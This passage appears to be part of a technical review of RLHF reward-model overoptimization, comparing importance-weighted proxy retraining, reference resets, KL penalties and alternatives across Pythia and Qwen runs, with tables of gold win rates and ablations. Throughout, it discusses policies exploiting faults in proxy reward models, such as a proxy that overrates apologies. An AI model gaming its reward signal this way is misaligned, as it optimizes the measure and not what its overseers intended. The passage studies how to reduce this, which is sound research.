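These figures roughly show how much the training distribution can matter. Moving from none of the policy's own pairs to all of them raised accuracy on policy samples by 7.3 points and lowered it on the UltraFeedback responses by 13.2. Half the pairs gave most of the gain. However, the shift is between different models' outputs, and the new pairs had gold labels, so off-policy correction of a policy's own earlier outputs may well help less.

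Razin and colleagues added a sixth reward model by compressing the gold scores while preserving their order. It had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111, and it raised gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on policy samples, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation does not establish a general rule, because it comes from so few reward models, one of which was built to separate accuracy from variance.

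Accuracy mattered more with longer training. Gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect proxies and sometimes fell, while accurate reward models generally reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence. Off-policy correction happens after a policy has trained for a while, so accuracy probably matters more there than in Razin and colleagues' first few passes. Even so, a comparison should record reward variance on the current policy's outputs. In the table, the variance doubles as accuracy rises, and a reweighted proxy could likewise speed up learning by spreading the scores further apart, with little change in the rankings.

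*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) had already found a weak link between accuracy and results. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of labels flipped, then used each as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 proxy-gold pairs. They measured policy regret, the shortfall from optimizing the proxy instead of the gold model, by comparing the gold reward gained in each case. The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies of similar accuracy sometimes led to very different amounts of overoptimization.

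Testing on responses from the model being optimized did not consistently help. It lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. This is limited evidence against policy-sample accuracy because Wen and colleagues sampled from the model before optimization, so they did not test outputs that optimization had changed. Their proxies' errors also came from flipped labels, which affect all kinds of responses. The source of the test responses should matter more when the errors come from distribution shift.

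The choice of prompts also matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a general reward model benchmark, reports that its accuracy scores are a good guide to best-of-n performance, but that high scores are necessary, not sufficient, for success in RLHF. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on this benchmark predicted policy improvement much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did, and even correlated negatively with improvement. A benchmark score is therefore a poor substitute for testing a reweighted proxy on the target task.

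Wen and colleagues also found that sampling five responses per prompt for the test and comparing all of them raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67. The most informative pairs for PPO combined a response with a high gold score and a middling one, while those for best-of-n combined a middling response and a poor one. A proxy that scores bad summaries low may still be unable to rank good ones, so accuracy on the pairs with the highest gold scores is worth reporting separately.

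## Measuring gold reward after PPO and GRPO

A more accurate proxy is useful only if the policy trained against it produces better responses. Ackermann and colleagues compared final policies by gold win rate, the share of prompts on which the gold model scores the policy's response above the dataset's reference response. They tested six pairs of task and model, four on Reddit summaries and two on the shortened Alpaca-Farm chatbot task.

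### Results for six pairs of task and model

In the table below, "uncorrected" means ordinary PPO or GRPO with a fixed, unweighted proxy, and m is the number of training rounds. Win rates are percentages. The last column is the m = 3 win rate minus the uncorrected win rate, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Algorithm | Seeds | Starting policy | Uncorrected | Corrected, m = 2 | Corrected, m = 3 | Gain |
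|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | PPO | 3 | 17.8 ± 4.5 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 71.4 ± 2.9 | 73.6 ± 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | PPO | 1 | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 9.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | PPO | 1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 | 28.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | GRPO | 1 | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 14.9 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | PPO | 1 | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 3.2 |
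| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | PPO | 1 | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 3.4 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over seeds. The gains belong to the whole procedure, resets included.

Corrected reward models did better in all six rows, but only the first row has more than one seed. In that row, the difference is 10.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 16 points. If single runs in the other rows vary as much as these did, the difference between one corrected and one uncorrected run has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The other summarization gains are nearly three times that or more, while the chatbot gains are about that size. The Alpaca-Farm validation split also has only 2,000 prompts before length filtering, so each win rate has a standard error of about one point even for a fixed policy.

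Most of the gain usually comes from the first retraining. On summaries, one reweighted proxy accounts for 8.5 of the 10.7 points gained by Pythia 1B and 13.7 of the 14.9 gained by Pythia 6.9B. Only Pythia 2.8B improves a lot with the second retraining. Extra reinforcement learning can't explain the lead over ordinary PPO at m = 2, because those summarization runs used 200,000 samples and ordinary PPO used 300,000.

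The same gain in win rate can mean a larger improvement for a policy that already wins 80% of the time, because it has less room to rise. Measured by odds, correction helps Qwen on summaries more than it helps Pythia 1B, multiplying the odds of beating the reference by 2.1 for Qwen and 1.6 for Pythia 1B.

A win rate also counts narrow and wide wins alike. In one sample post, the writer asks whether a $500 video game is too generous a birthday present. The gold model scored the human-written reference at −4.88, the PPO summary at −8.63 and the corrected policy's summary at −5.41. For a post about a dog that ate chocolate, the three scores were −12.7, −9.43 and −7.06. The corrected policy's summary scores more than two points higher than PPO's in both cases, but neither case changes the win rate, because both policies lose to the first reference and beat the second.

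The average gold score reflects such improvements, rising from −8.62 under PPO to −7.28 with m = 3 in a single-seed comparison with Pythia 1B. Both corrected summaries end with a request for advice ("Help/advice" and "Any advice appreciated"), which is a small reason for caution. Two chosen examples prove little, but a proxy and a gold model might both reward a stock ending more than people would.

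On the chatbot task, Ackermann and colleagues checked whether the corrected policy had become repetitive. They drew 20 responses from the Qwen model for each of 256 prompts and grouped those with the same meaning. The average number of groups per prompt fell from 11.90 under PPO to 11.31 with m = 3. Correction reduced variety slightly, but the policy showed no sign of collapsing onto a few answers.

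### How gold score changes during training

The final win rates don't show when the two methods diverge. For Pythia 1B on summaries, Ackermann and colleagues plotted gold score against the number of training samples and against KL divergence from the starting policy, with three seeds per method. The corrected and uncorrected curves are the same until the first retraining, at 100,000 samples. After that, gold score improves markedly with correction but stagnates under ordinary PPO.

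The corrected method moves its KL reference, so the same penalty lets the policy go further from where it started. A higher gold score after 300,000 samples could therefore come from the extra distance alone. Plotting gold score against KL divergence takes that distance into account. The corrected policy had a better trade-off between the two than PPO did at any penalty strength in a separate sweep, though the methods can be compared only at KL divergences that both reach.

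The shaded confidence intervals on these plots overstate how certain the results are. Ackermann and colleagues bootstrapped them, which means they resampled the runs with replacement many times and measured how much the average varied. With three runs, the common percentile version of a 95% bootstrap interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest. The range of three independent runs contains the true median only 75% of the time.

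A stall in gold reward counts as overoptimization only while proxy reward keeps rising. PPO's gold reward can also flatten because the KL penalty has come to balance the reward, which probably happened to some extent here. In the sweep, PPO reached a higher gold score with β = 0.03 than with the β = 0.05 used in the main runs. If the policy had already passed the point where the proxy was useful, a weaker penalty should have lowered the gold score.

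A longer run on one seed gives some idea of where the corrected curve levels off:

| Pythia 1B, summaries | PPO | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold win rate | 59.7% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 74.4% | 74.9% |

The third round adds 3.1 points, the fourth 2.7 and the fifth 0.5. The last gain is well within the noise of a single run, and Ackermann and colleagues describe the win rate as apparently saturating. By then the policy has trained on 500,000 samples, compared with 300,000 for ordinary PPO. The extra training is unlikely to explain the 15-point lead, because PPO had stagnated well before the end.

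Correction therefore delays the plateau and raises it. These runs can't show whether it also prevents the eventual fall in gold reward, because the penalty stopped the policies before any large fall. Wolf and colleagues used a far weaker penalty, β = 0.0001, and saw gold scores drop below zero beyond a KL of about 200 nats in their first round. Ackermann and colleagues' plot of runs with different retraining intervals extends to only about 80 nats. A direct test would lower β in both arms and train until the uncorrected policy's gold reward clearly fell, recording proxy reward on the same outputs. The proxy scores are needed to tell whether the proxy-gold gap has narrowed, since proxy reward may have risen by as much as gold reward.

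### Weak baselines and the largest gain

The 28.1-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is by far the largest in the main table, but much of it comes from a poor baseline. Ordinary PPO reached only 47.3% with this model, compared with 62.9% with Pythia 1B, even though the larger model started from a better policy. On Pythia 2.8B, ordinary PPO also scored 17.5 points lower than direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a reward model.

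Poor tuning is the most likely explanation, though an unlucky seed could have contributed. Ackermann and colleagues used β = 0.05 for both Pythia 1B and 2.8B and did not tune it before the main runs because they lacked computing time. For DPO, they tried four penalty strengths on Pythia 1B and kept the best. When the later sweep favoured β = 0.03 for PPO, they left the main results unchanged, reasoning that they had not tuned the corrected method either. PPO and the corrected method therefore got the same tuning effort, but a single fixed β can still suit one much better than the other, especially when only one moves its KL reference.

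The 2026 follow-up by Ackermann and colleagues provides a check, using the same summarization task, gold model and number of preference pairs but with GRPO in place of PPO. They chose β from six values for Pythia 1B and four for Pythia 2.8B. The table compares those results with the 2025 ones, and its last column shows the corrected run's lead over the best of the three baselines.

| Summarization model | PPO or GRPO, 2025 | DPO, 2025 | GRPO, 2026 | Corrected, m = 3 | Lead |
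|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 10.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 68.5% | 75.4% | 6.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | not run | 79.8% | 9.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 82.5% | 89.6% | 7.1 |

With a tuned baseline, the apparent gain for Pythia 2.8B drops from 28.1 points to 6.9. The baselines for Pythia 1B and Qwen look sound, since GRPO did about as well as PPO on both. The Pythia 6.9B baseline looks weak, because it scored below both DPO on the same model and the tuned GRPO run on the smaller 2.8B model. Weighted Preference Optimization, the DPO variant described earlier, reached 71.5% on Pythia 6.9B, which cuts the lead there to 8.3 points.

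These leads come partly from comparing separate studies with different starting policies and algorithms, and they compare tuned baselines with an untuned method. Tuning β for the corrected runs might widen the leads again. Even so, a lead of 7 to 11 points on summarization reflects the evidence better than the main table's range of 9 to 28. On the chatbot task, the same comparison gives the corrected runs leads of only 0.9 points with Pythia 1B and 1.9 points with Qwen, where the best other method reached 23.6% and 67.6%.

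### What relabelling suggests about the ceiling

Without a ceiling run, the share of the gap that any of these gains closes depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. For Pythia 1B, the whole procedure's gain of 10.7 points would close 88% of the gap if the ceiling were a win rate of 75%, 48% if it were 85%, and 33% if it were 95%.

Wolf and colleagues, who used four rounds of fresh gold labels, come closest to measuring a ceiling. They averaged the curves over eight seeds in most variants. They got their best results by restarting the policy from the supervised model each round and training a new proxy on all the pairs so far. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive at KL divergences where the first-round policies had collapsed. The same was true when they trained the proxy only on the newest pairs, the version most like the ceiling arm for off-policy correction. Keeping all the pairs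 helped mostly at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats.

They also measured the proxy-gold gap more directly than a win rate does. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 held-out instructions with both reward models, put the two sets of scores on a common scale, and computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions. This measure is meant to catch disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, which matter most for optimizing the policy and which an average can hide. The discrepancy first fell as the policy approached the outputs in the proxy's training data. It then rose again at high KL divergence in all four rounds, fastest in the first. Fresh labels thus shifted the region where the proxy was reliable, but the proxy was still unreliable outside it. The same measurement would also work for comparing reweighted and unweighted proxies,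 and it needs no labels beyond the gold scores.

Off-policy correction keeps training the current policy after each new proxy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, using a constant-size sample of the accumulated pairs, the policy could not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their weak penalty had let the policy drift far before the second round. In the 2025 runs, the first retraining came before any comparable collapse, which may be why continuing worked. An extra arm that trains a fresh copy of the starting policy on the reweighted proxy would show how much damage from the first round remains.

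A second hint about the ceiling comes from the formula that Gao and colleagues derived for repeated relabelling. If each of k rounds covers the same distance δ, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, the total distance is kδ and the formula simplifies to

R = kδ (a − b log δ).

Every round of fresh labels then adds the same amount of gold reward. The corrected run above instead gained 3.1, 2.7 and 0.5 points in its last three rounds. The old pairs may stop providing useful information as the policy's outputs become less like them, and fresh labels would help most at that point.

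The comparison is loose because win rates compress gold scores and the rounds may not cover equal distances. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the gains shrank after about three rounds even with fresh labels, so some levelling off would be normal even if the weights were correct.

None of this gives a number for the ceiling on the 2025 task. Wolf and colleagues used smaller proxies and far fewer labels, so their first proxy had much more room for improvement.

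### Other ways to update a proxy without new labels

Importance weighting competes with methods that train the proxy on the policy's new outputs without needing judgements of them. Of these, reward learning on policy, introduced in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024), has the most direct comparison. Its synthetic-preference version, the baseline described earlier, groups the policy's responses to each prompt by meaning. It skips prompts on which too few responses agree, and otherwise prefers the highest-scoring response in the largest group. The proxy then trains on these pairs and the original human-labelled ones, and policy training restarts from the supervised model.

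In the original experiments, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on AlpacaFarm, this raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model from 46.8% for PPO to 50.2%, as judged by language models standing in for people. With human judges, the win rate rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. On 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so these gains are modest.

They mostly did not carry over to the 2025 comparison. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs the synthetic preferences gave:

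| Task and model | PPO | Synthetic preferences | Corrected, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 ± 2.7% | 57.1 ± 9.7% | 71.4 ± 2.9% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% | 87.7% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 25.3% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% | 68.5% |

On summaries, the fair comparison is at m = 2, where both methods trained on 200,000 samples. Importance weighting came out ahead in every row, while synthetic preferences beat ordinary PPO in only one. The spread over three seeds was large, at 9.7 points, so the 5.8-point deficit against PPO on Pythia 1B is only about one standard error. Such variation is plausible when the policy itself produces the labels. The smaller models in this comparison may also agree on good answers less often than LLaMA 7B does.

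Differences in implementation are another possible reason. Lang and colleagues link to their code, but Ackermann and colleagues report finding no public implementation and wrote their own. Their version uses a larger model to compare meanings and requires four agreeing responses instead of five, because they found that both changes helped slightly.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses domain adaptation instead. Its method, DIAL, needs labelled pairs from one distribution and unlabelled responses from another. The reward model has two output heads on a shared language model. The reward head learns from the labelled pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second head, a critic, learns to distinguish the two sets of responses by estimating the Wasserstein distance between their internal representations, which is roughly the least effort needed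 to rearrange one distribution into the other. Training then updates the language model to reduce this distance, so that the reward head receives similar representations of responses from both distributions.

For RLHF, DIAL takes its labels from the old preference pairs and its new responses from the current policy. After each pass of PPO over the prompts, the policy generates one response per prompt and the reward model adapts to them. Importance weighting can only re-emphasize pairs already in the dataset, but DIAL can use responses unlike any of them, because the Wasserstein distance remains meaningful for distributions that don't overlap. However, Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the model can align the two sets of representations and still carry over the wrong preference rule. In their example, training on lists of fruit with a vegetable as the odd one out could teach the rule "not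 fruit", which fails when the odd one out is a fruit among vegetables.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL during PPO with a Gemma model of about 2 billion parameters and 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that a model should either answer or refuse. A larger language model judged whether the policy made the right choice, and this judgment served as the true reward. Over three seeds, the policy's true reward rose faster with DIAL than with a fixed proxy, and DIAL also gave higher true reward on held-out prompts. They plot these results as curves and don't report final values.

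The evidence that adaptation improves the proxy is stronger. With a reward model trained on English preferences and tested on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations, adaptation raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. But the PPO test has the same weakness as the 2025 study. The DIAL arm gets extra reward-model training after every pass and the baseline gets none, so the comparison can't separate the effect of domain adaptation from that of retraining in general. The task is also much narrower than summarization, with only a single yes-or-no decision to learn.

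Two papers let the reward model change along with the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's hidden states, its internal activations while processing a response, into the reward model, on the premise that these states change as the policy learns to exploit a fault in the reward model. In one of the paper's examples, the fault is that the reward model scores apologies highly. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains the reward model on the policy's own samples with a contrastive loss, anchored to a second head that predicts the average reward of a group of responses. Both methods target the same drift as importance weighting, but they change the reward model's inputs or training data, so their results would not show whether weighting the old pairs helps.

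No one seems to have published an independent replication of the reweighting result by December 2026. The follow-up by Ackermann and colleagues reports summarization results for DPO, GRPO and reference resets, but not for a reweighted proxy.

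## Separating the weights from the resets that come with them

At every retraining, the corrected runs get a new proxy, a new KL reference and a fresh value network. Importance weights affect only the proxy, so much of the 7 to 11 point lead on summarization may come from the resets. Ackermann and colleagues tested each reset separately in 2025, and in a 2026 follow-up they studied reference resets at length without any reweighting. The resets could account for most or all of the gain on the Pythia models, but the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B are harder to explain that way.

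### The 2025 ablation

The ablation used Pythia 1B on summaries, with one random seed. In the two arms that tested a single reset, PPO kept training against the original proxy.

| Arm | Gold win rate | Gain over PPO | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | | −8.62 |
| PPO, value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% | 0.4 | −8.41 |
| PPO, new KL reference | 67.5% | 7.9 | −7.71 |
| Full method, m = 2 | 68.6% | 9.0 | −7.56 |
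| Full method, m = 3 | 71.7% | 12.1 | −7.28 |

The new reference alone gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points that the full method gained over three rounds, or 65%. The other 4.2 points came from the retrained proxies, their weights, the value reset and any interactions among the changes. The new reference's share of the improvement in gold score was similar, at 0.91 out of 1.34. The value reset alone gained 0.4 points in one run, which is indistinguishable from zero. Ackermann and colleagues tested it partly because resetting a network's parameters has helped in continuous control tasks.

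The remaining 4.2 points are also not far above the noise. If the difference between two single runs again has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, two equally good methods would differ by at least 4.2 points in about one comparison in five. The true noise may be smaller, because arms with the same seed would share a starting policy and preference pairs.

The comparison also depends on how long each arm trained. Ackermann and colleagues don't give the number of samples or resets for the two reset arms. The most natural assumption is that both followed the m = 3 schedule, with 300,000 samples and two resets, which leaves a remainder of 4.2 points. If the new-reference arm instead had 200,000 samples and one reset, it should be compared with the m = 2 run, and the remainder falls to 1.1 points.

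The ablation doesn't establish that moving the reference matters more than retraining the proxy. Retraining adds 4.2 points when the reference already moves, but no arm combined a reweighted proxy with the old reference, so we don't know what retraining would achieve by itself. If it also reached 67.5%, each change would add 7.9 points alone and 4.2 on top of the other, and the two would deserve equal credit. The ablation does show that much of the gain is available without a new proxy.

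The 4.2 points are the relevant figure for deciding whether to use the method, because moving the reference takes almost no extra computation, while the two retrainings account for the method's 19% longer running time.

### A moving reference and a weaker penalty

Because a moving reference weakens the KL penalty, the 7.9 points could simply mean that β = 0.05 was too strong. In the 2026 follow-up, Ackermann and colleagues worked out how much weaker the penalty effectively becomes. For a proxy r and a reference policy π_ref, the policy with the highest penalized reward is

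π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ).

If training reaches this optimum and the result becomes the next reference, the next round multiplies by the same exponential again. After k rounds with one proxy,

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) exp( k r(x, y) / β ).

Training for k rounds on the same reward, each with a penalty of β towards the previous round's policy, has the same optimum as a single round with a penalty of β/k towards the starting policy. For example, three rounds at β = 0.05 correspond to one long round at about 0.017.

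In 2025, Ackermann and colleagues tested a range of penalty strengths that covers this value. They ran ordinary PPO with β at 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001, and compared the results with the full method at m = 3. Choosing a better β improved PPO's gold score, but no setting matched the full method's best gold score or its gold score at a given KL divergence. A weaker penalty therefore explains only part of the full method's gain. However, the sweep did not include a run with a new reference and the original proxy, so it doesn't show whether the extra benefit came from the moving reference or from the retrained proxies.

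The formula also suggests how retraining could help without any weighting. If each round has its own proxy, the exponents add up to

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) exp( [ r₁(x, y) + r₂(x, y) + r₃(x, y) ] / β ).

This is the optimal policy for the average of the three proxies, with a penalty of β/3. Moving the reference while replacing the proxy therefore works like training against an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models. Averaging partly cancels errors from the random seed but not errors from the shared preference pairs. Ackermann and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles of reward models improved the final policy. Three proxies trained with every weight equal to one would give the same kind of average, so some of the remaining 4.2 points could come from this effect. The derivation assumes that each round converges, which is roughly what the long rounds of 100,000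 samples were meant to achieve.

### Reference resets without reweighting

On the summarization task, the 2026 follow-up compared GRPO with a fixed reference against GRPO with reference resets, keeping the proxy fixed in both. For the Pythia models, Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each method.

| Summarization model | Starting policy | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets | Change |
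|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% | +15.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% | +7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% | +16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% | −0.5 |

Resets helped three of the four models by a wide margin. With resets, Pythia 1B beat the larger Pythia 2.8B trained the same way. The study does not report how much these figures vary across seeds, so a difference of one or two points between single runs, like this reversal, means little. The gains of 8 to 16 points are harder to attribute to chance, especially as they occur in both model families.

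Resets had no similar effect on DPO, which also has a reference policy. Adding them changed its win rate by −0.4 points on Pythia 1B, −1.4 on Pythia 2.8B, −0.2 on Qwen 0.5B and +1.8 on Qwen 1.5B. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help a policy avoid faults in a reward model's scores, which DPO does not use. Another possible reason is that DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so moving its reference policy does not lead it to new ones.

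On the AlpacaFarm chatbot task, resets made no consistent difference. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model, both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The win rate was 16.9% with an ordinary KL penalty and 17.4% with resets for Qwen 0.5B, 27.6% and 27.1% for Qwen 1.5B, and 52.8% and 49.2% for Qwen 3B. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline twice more for the 1.5B model. Over the three runs, the average was 30.4% with the ordinary penalty and 30.6% with resets, though single runs ranged from 22.3% to 42.4%. Runs lasted at most 1,000 gradient steps for the 1.5B model and 500 for the others, and stopped earlier if the training win rate peaked. Resets were 200 steps apart, so each run had time for only a few.

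Other groups have also had mixed results. Resets are common in training for mathematical reasoning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that DeepSeekMath moved the reference whenever it retrained its reward model, and that ProRL and DeepSeek-R1 moved it periodically. *ARMOR* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, reached a higher performance ceiling with resets every 80, 120 or 160 steps than with none. But *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found no substantial improvement when two of its baselines updated their reference policy at every iteration. Those baselines penalize differences in the states that a policy visits, so they are less like the RLHF setup.

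### Tests against weaker and scheduled penalties

ProRL resets the reference policy because the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from it, eventually outweighing the reward. A reset brings the penalty back to zero. If that were the whole explanation, a smaller KL coefficient β should work equally well.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Pythia 1B by sweeping β for GRPO with a fixed reference. No setting matched the gold score that resets achieved at comparable KL divergences. The runs with resets differed from the others only in the reference and the penalty strength. The comparison therefore tests a moving reference against weaker penalties with the same proxy throughout, which the 2025 sweep did not do.

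A second comparison used the β/k rule to choose the penalties. One run had resets and β = 0.3, while the other had a fixed reference and β = 0.06, which is 0.3 divided by five. At step 1,200, the proxy rewards were roughly the same, as the rule predicts, but gold reward was significantly higher with resets. Step 1,200 is the end of the sixth period, so the effective penalty of the reset run is 0.05 instead of 0.06, but a difference this small is unlikely to matter.

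This is direct evidence about the proxy-gold gap. Two policies scored equally well on the same kind of proxy, yet one scored considerably higher on the gold reward model, and neither run used importance weights. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the formula for the optimal policy can't explain the benefit, because it predicts the same policy in both cases. The cause must lie in how training proceeds before it reaches an optimum.

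They then tried lowering the penalty during training. In period i, a penalty of weight β/i pulled the policy towards the supervised model that training started from, which gave each period the same optimum as the corresponding period with resets. This schedule clearly improved on a constant β but did not match resets. Part of the benefit of resets therefore comes from relaxing the penalty gradually, and the rest depends on what the penalty pulls the policy towards. After a reset, that is the outputs the policy had just learned to produce, whereas under the schedule it is still the supervised model.

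### Flatter optima as an explanation

Ackermann and colleagues' main explanation is that resets lead the policy to flatter optima of the proxy reward, where the proxy is more accurate. They call an optimum flat if changing the policy's parameters within a certain radius lowers expected proxy reward only slightly. Gradient descent tends to find such optima because its finite steps act like a small penalty on the size of the gradient.

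To connect parameters with responses, they treat a response as a point μ + Z, where μ is the policy's average response and Z is Gaussian noise. Suppose that moving μ by up to a distance D lowers expected proxy reward by at most ε. The slope of the proxy reward at μ is then at most

G = ε/D + M D/2 + M × (average length of Z),

where M limits how quickly the slope can change from one response to the next. Two responses within a distance δ of each other can differ in proxy reward by more than K only if at least one of them is further from μ than

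s = (K/δ − G) / M.

A flatter optimum has a smaller ε, which lowers G and increases the safe distance s. With D = 1, M = 0.2, an average noise length of 1 and K/δ = 1, reducing ε from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers G from 0.7 to 0.4 and doubles s from 1.5 to 3. Fewer of the policy's responses then fall outside the safe distance, so fewer pairs of similar responses get very different scores. These overconfident pairs raise the proxy's loss on policy samples.

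On this account, each reset lets the policy increase its reward again, starting from the flatter region where it had settled. With a fixed reference, the penalty eventually balances the reward, and further training can make the optimum flatter but can't raise the reward much.

If the explanation is right, longer periods between resets should work better than short ones. Ackermann and colleagues compared different periods in 1,500-step training runs with Pythia 1B, and longer periods generally gave more gold reward at a given KL divergence. They kept to 200 steps because 400 took too much computation. Longer periods also mean fewer resets and a stronger effective penalty, so gold reward at equal KL divergence is a fairer measure than the final score.

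In 2025, Ackermann and colleagues suspected that frequent retraining worked badly because the value network was inaccurate. But GRPO, which has no value network, also did better with longer periods between retrainings. Short periods may therefore also hurt because the policy never settles before the reference moves.

One set of runs fits the flatness account less well. If flat optima were the main source of the benefit, penalizing the gradient norm directly should provide much of it. On the same task with Pythia 1B, the best of four penalty strengths gave a win rate of 58.4%, below the 62.2% with ordinary GRPO and far below the 78.1% with resets. These were single-seed runs meant to compare ways of implementing the gradient penalty, so better tuning might have raised the figure. On AlpacaFarm, however, the gradient penalty beat resets for all three Qwen models in the main comparison.

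Flatness may therefore be only part of the explanation. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the scheduled penalty falls short of resets because a reset explicitly keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous period. That would help whether or not the region is flat. The experiments show that reference resets can raise gold reward without a better reward model, but the reason is less certain.

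### Comparing resets with the corrected runs

The 2026 results allow a rough comparison between resets alone and the full method of 2025.

| Summarization model | Corrected, m = 3 (2025) | Resets alone (2026) | Corrected minus resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 73.6% | 78.1% | −4.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 75.4% | 76.4% | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 89.6% | 82.0% | +7.6 |

On the Pythia models, resets alone did as well as the corrected runs or better. Pythia 1B reached 78.1% with resets, while the corrected method reached 74.9% even after five rounds in the longer single-seed run. Together with the 2025 ablation, this makes it plausible that the moving reference produced most of the corrected method's gain on these models. These results don't rule out a benefit from reweighting the proxy, which might improve the 2026 runs too.

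Qwen 2.5 1.5B, by contrast, provides the best evidence in either study that the corrected method does something that resets don't. Resets left its win rate unchanged, whereas the corrected run finished 9.1 points above PPO and 7.6 points above the 2026 run with resets. If single runs vary as much as they did for Pythia 1B, 7.6 points is a little over two standard deviations. The PPO and GRPO baselines were close, so a weak baseline can't account for the whole gain.

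The weights may not explain why the corrected run beat resets on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, because that run also trained new proxies and neither study included an arm with unweighted retraining. The pattern across models also fits poorly with the theory behind reweighting. If weights help because the proxy is too limited to fit the gold reward everywhere, a more capable base model should benefit less. Qwen 2.5 1.5B is probably the most capable base model in this table, judging by its win rates before and after reinforcement learning, yet it is the only one on which the corrected run beat resets.

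Several differences between the studies limit how far one can take the comparison:

- **Algorithm.** The corrected runs in the table used PPO, and the runs with resets used GRPO. A moving reference might help Qwen under PPO but not under GRPO. The new-reference arm of 2025 covered only Pythia 1B.
- **Penalty.** PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward of each token, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, so equal values of β don't mean equal strength. The corrected runs used untuned values, 0.05 for Pythia and 0.1 for Qwen. For GRPO with resets, Ackermann and colleagues tried five values on Pythia 1B and four on Pythia 2.8B, all between 0.2 and 0.4. They list no values for Qwen on this task, so a poor choice of β could have hidden a benefit.
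- **Training length.** A corrected run with m = 3 has two resets and 300,000 samples. A GRPO run of 1,500 steps with the default interval has seven resets. If its batch of 256 counts responses, it uses 384,000 of them, and if it counts prompts with eight responses each, about 3.1 million.
- **Starting policy.** Each study trained its own. For Qwen 1.5B, the initial win rate was 31.6% in 2025 and 28.1% in 2026.

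Tuning and more resets probably helped the 2026 runs on Pythia, so the corrected method's 4.5-point deficit there is only weak evidence that reweighting does harm. The same advantages make the Qwen result more surprising, unless β was badly chosen.

A PPO run on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the original proxy and two reference resets would remove most of these differences and take about as much compute as ordinary PPO. If it reached roughly 89%, the moving reference would explain the corrected run's gain on Qwen too. If it stayed near 81%, the gain would have to come from the new proxies, possibly with help from the value reset. Retraining those proxies with equal weights would then show whether the weighting matters.

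## Checking how much the weights change the training loss

No published study has retrained the proxy with equal weights, but a calculation can show how different that run would be. If the importance weights are nearly equal, the weighted and unweighted losses are nearly the same, and the weights can explain little of the gain. Ackermann and colleagues raised their weights to the power 0.001 in all the main language-model experiments, which probably left the weights within about 1% of one another.

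### Effective sample size and coverage

For n pairs with weights w₁ to wₙ, the effective sample size is

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single pair has all the weight. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change it. The earlier example with short and long answers had weights of 0.16, 0.64, 0.64 and 2.56, which give an effective sample size of 4² / 7.40, or 2.16, so the four weighted pairs are about as informative as two equally weighted ones.

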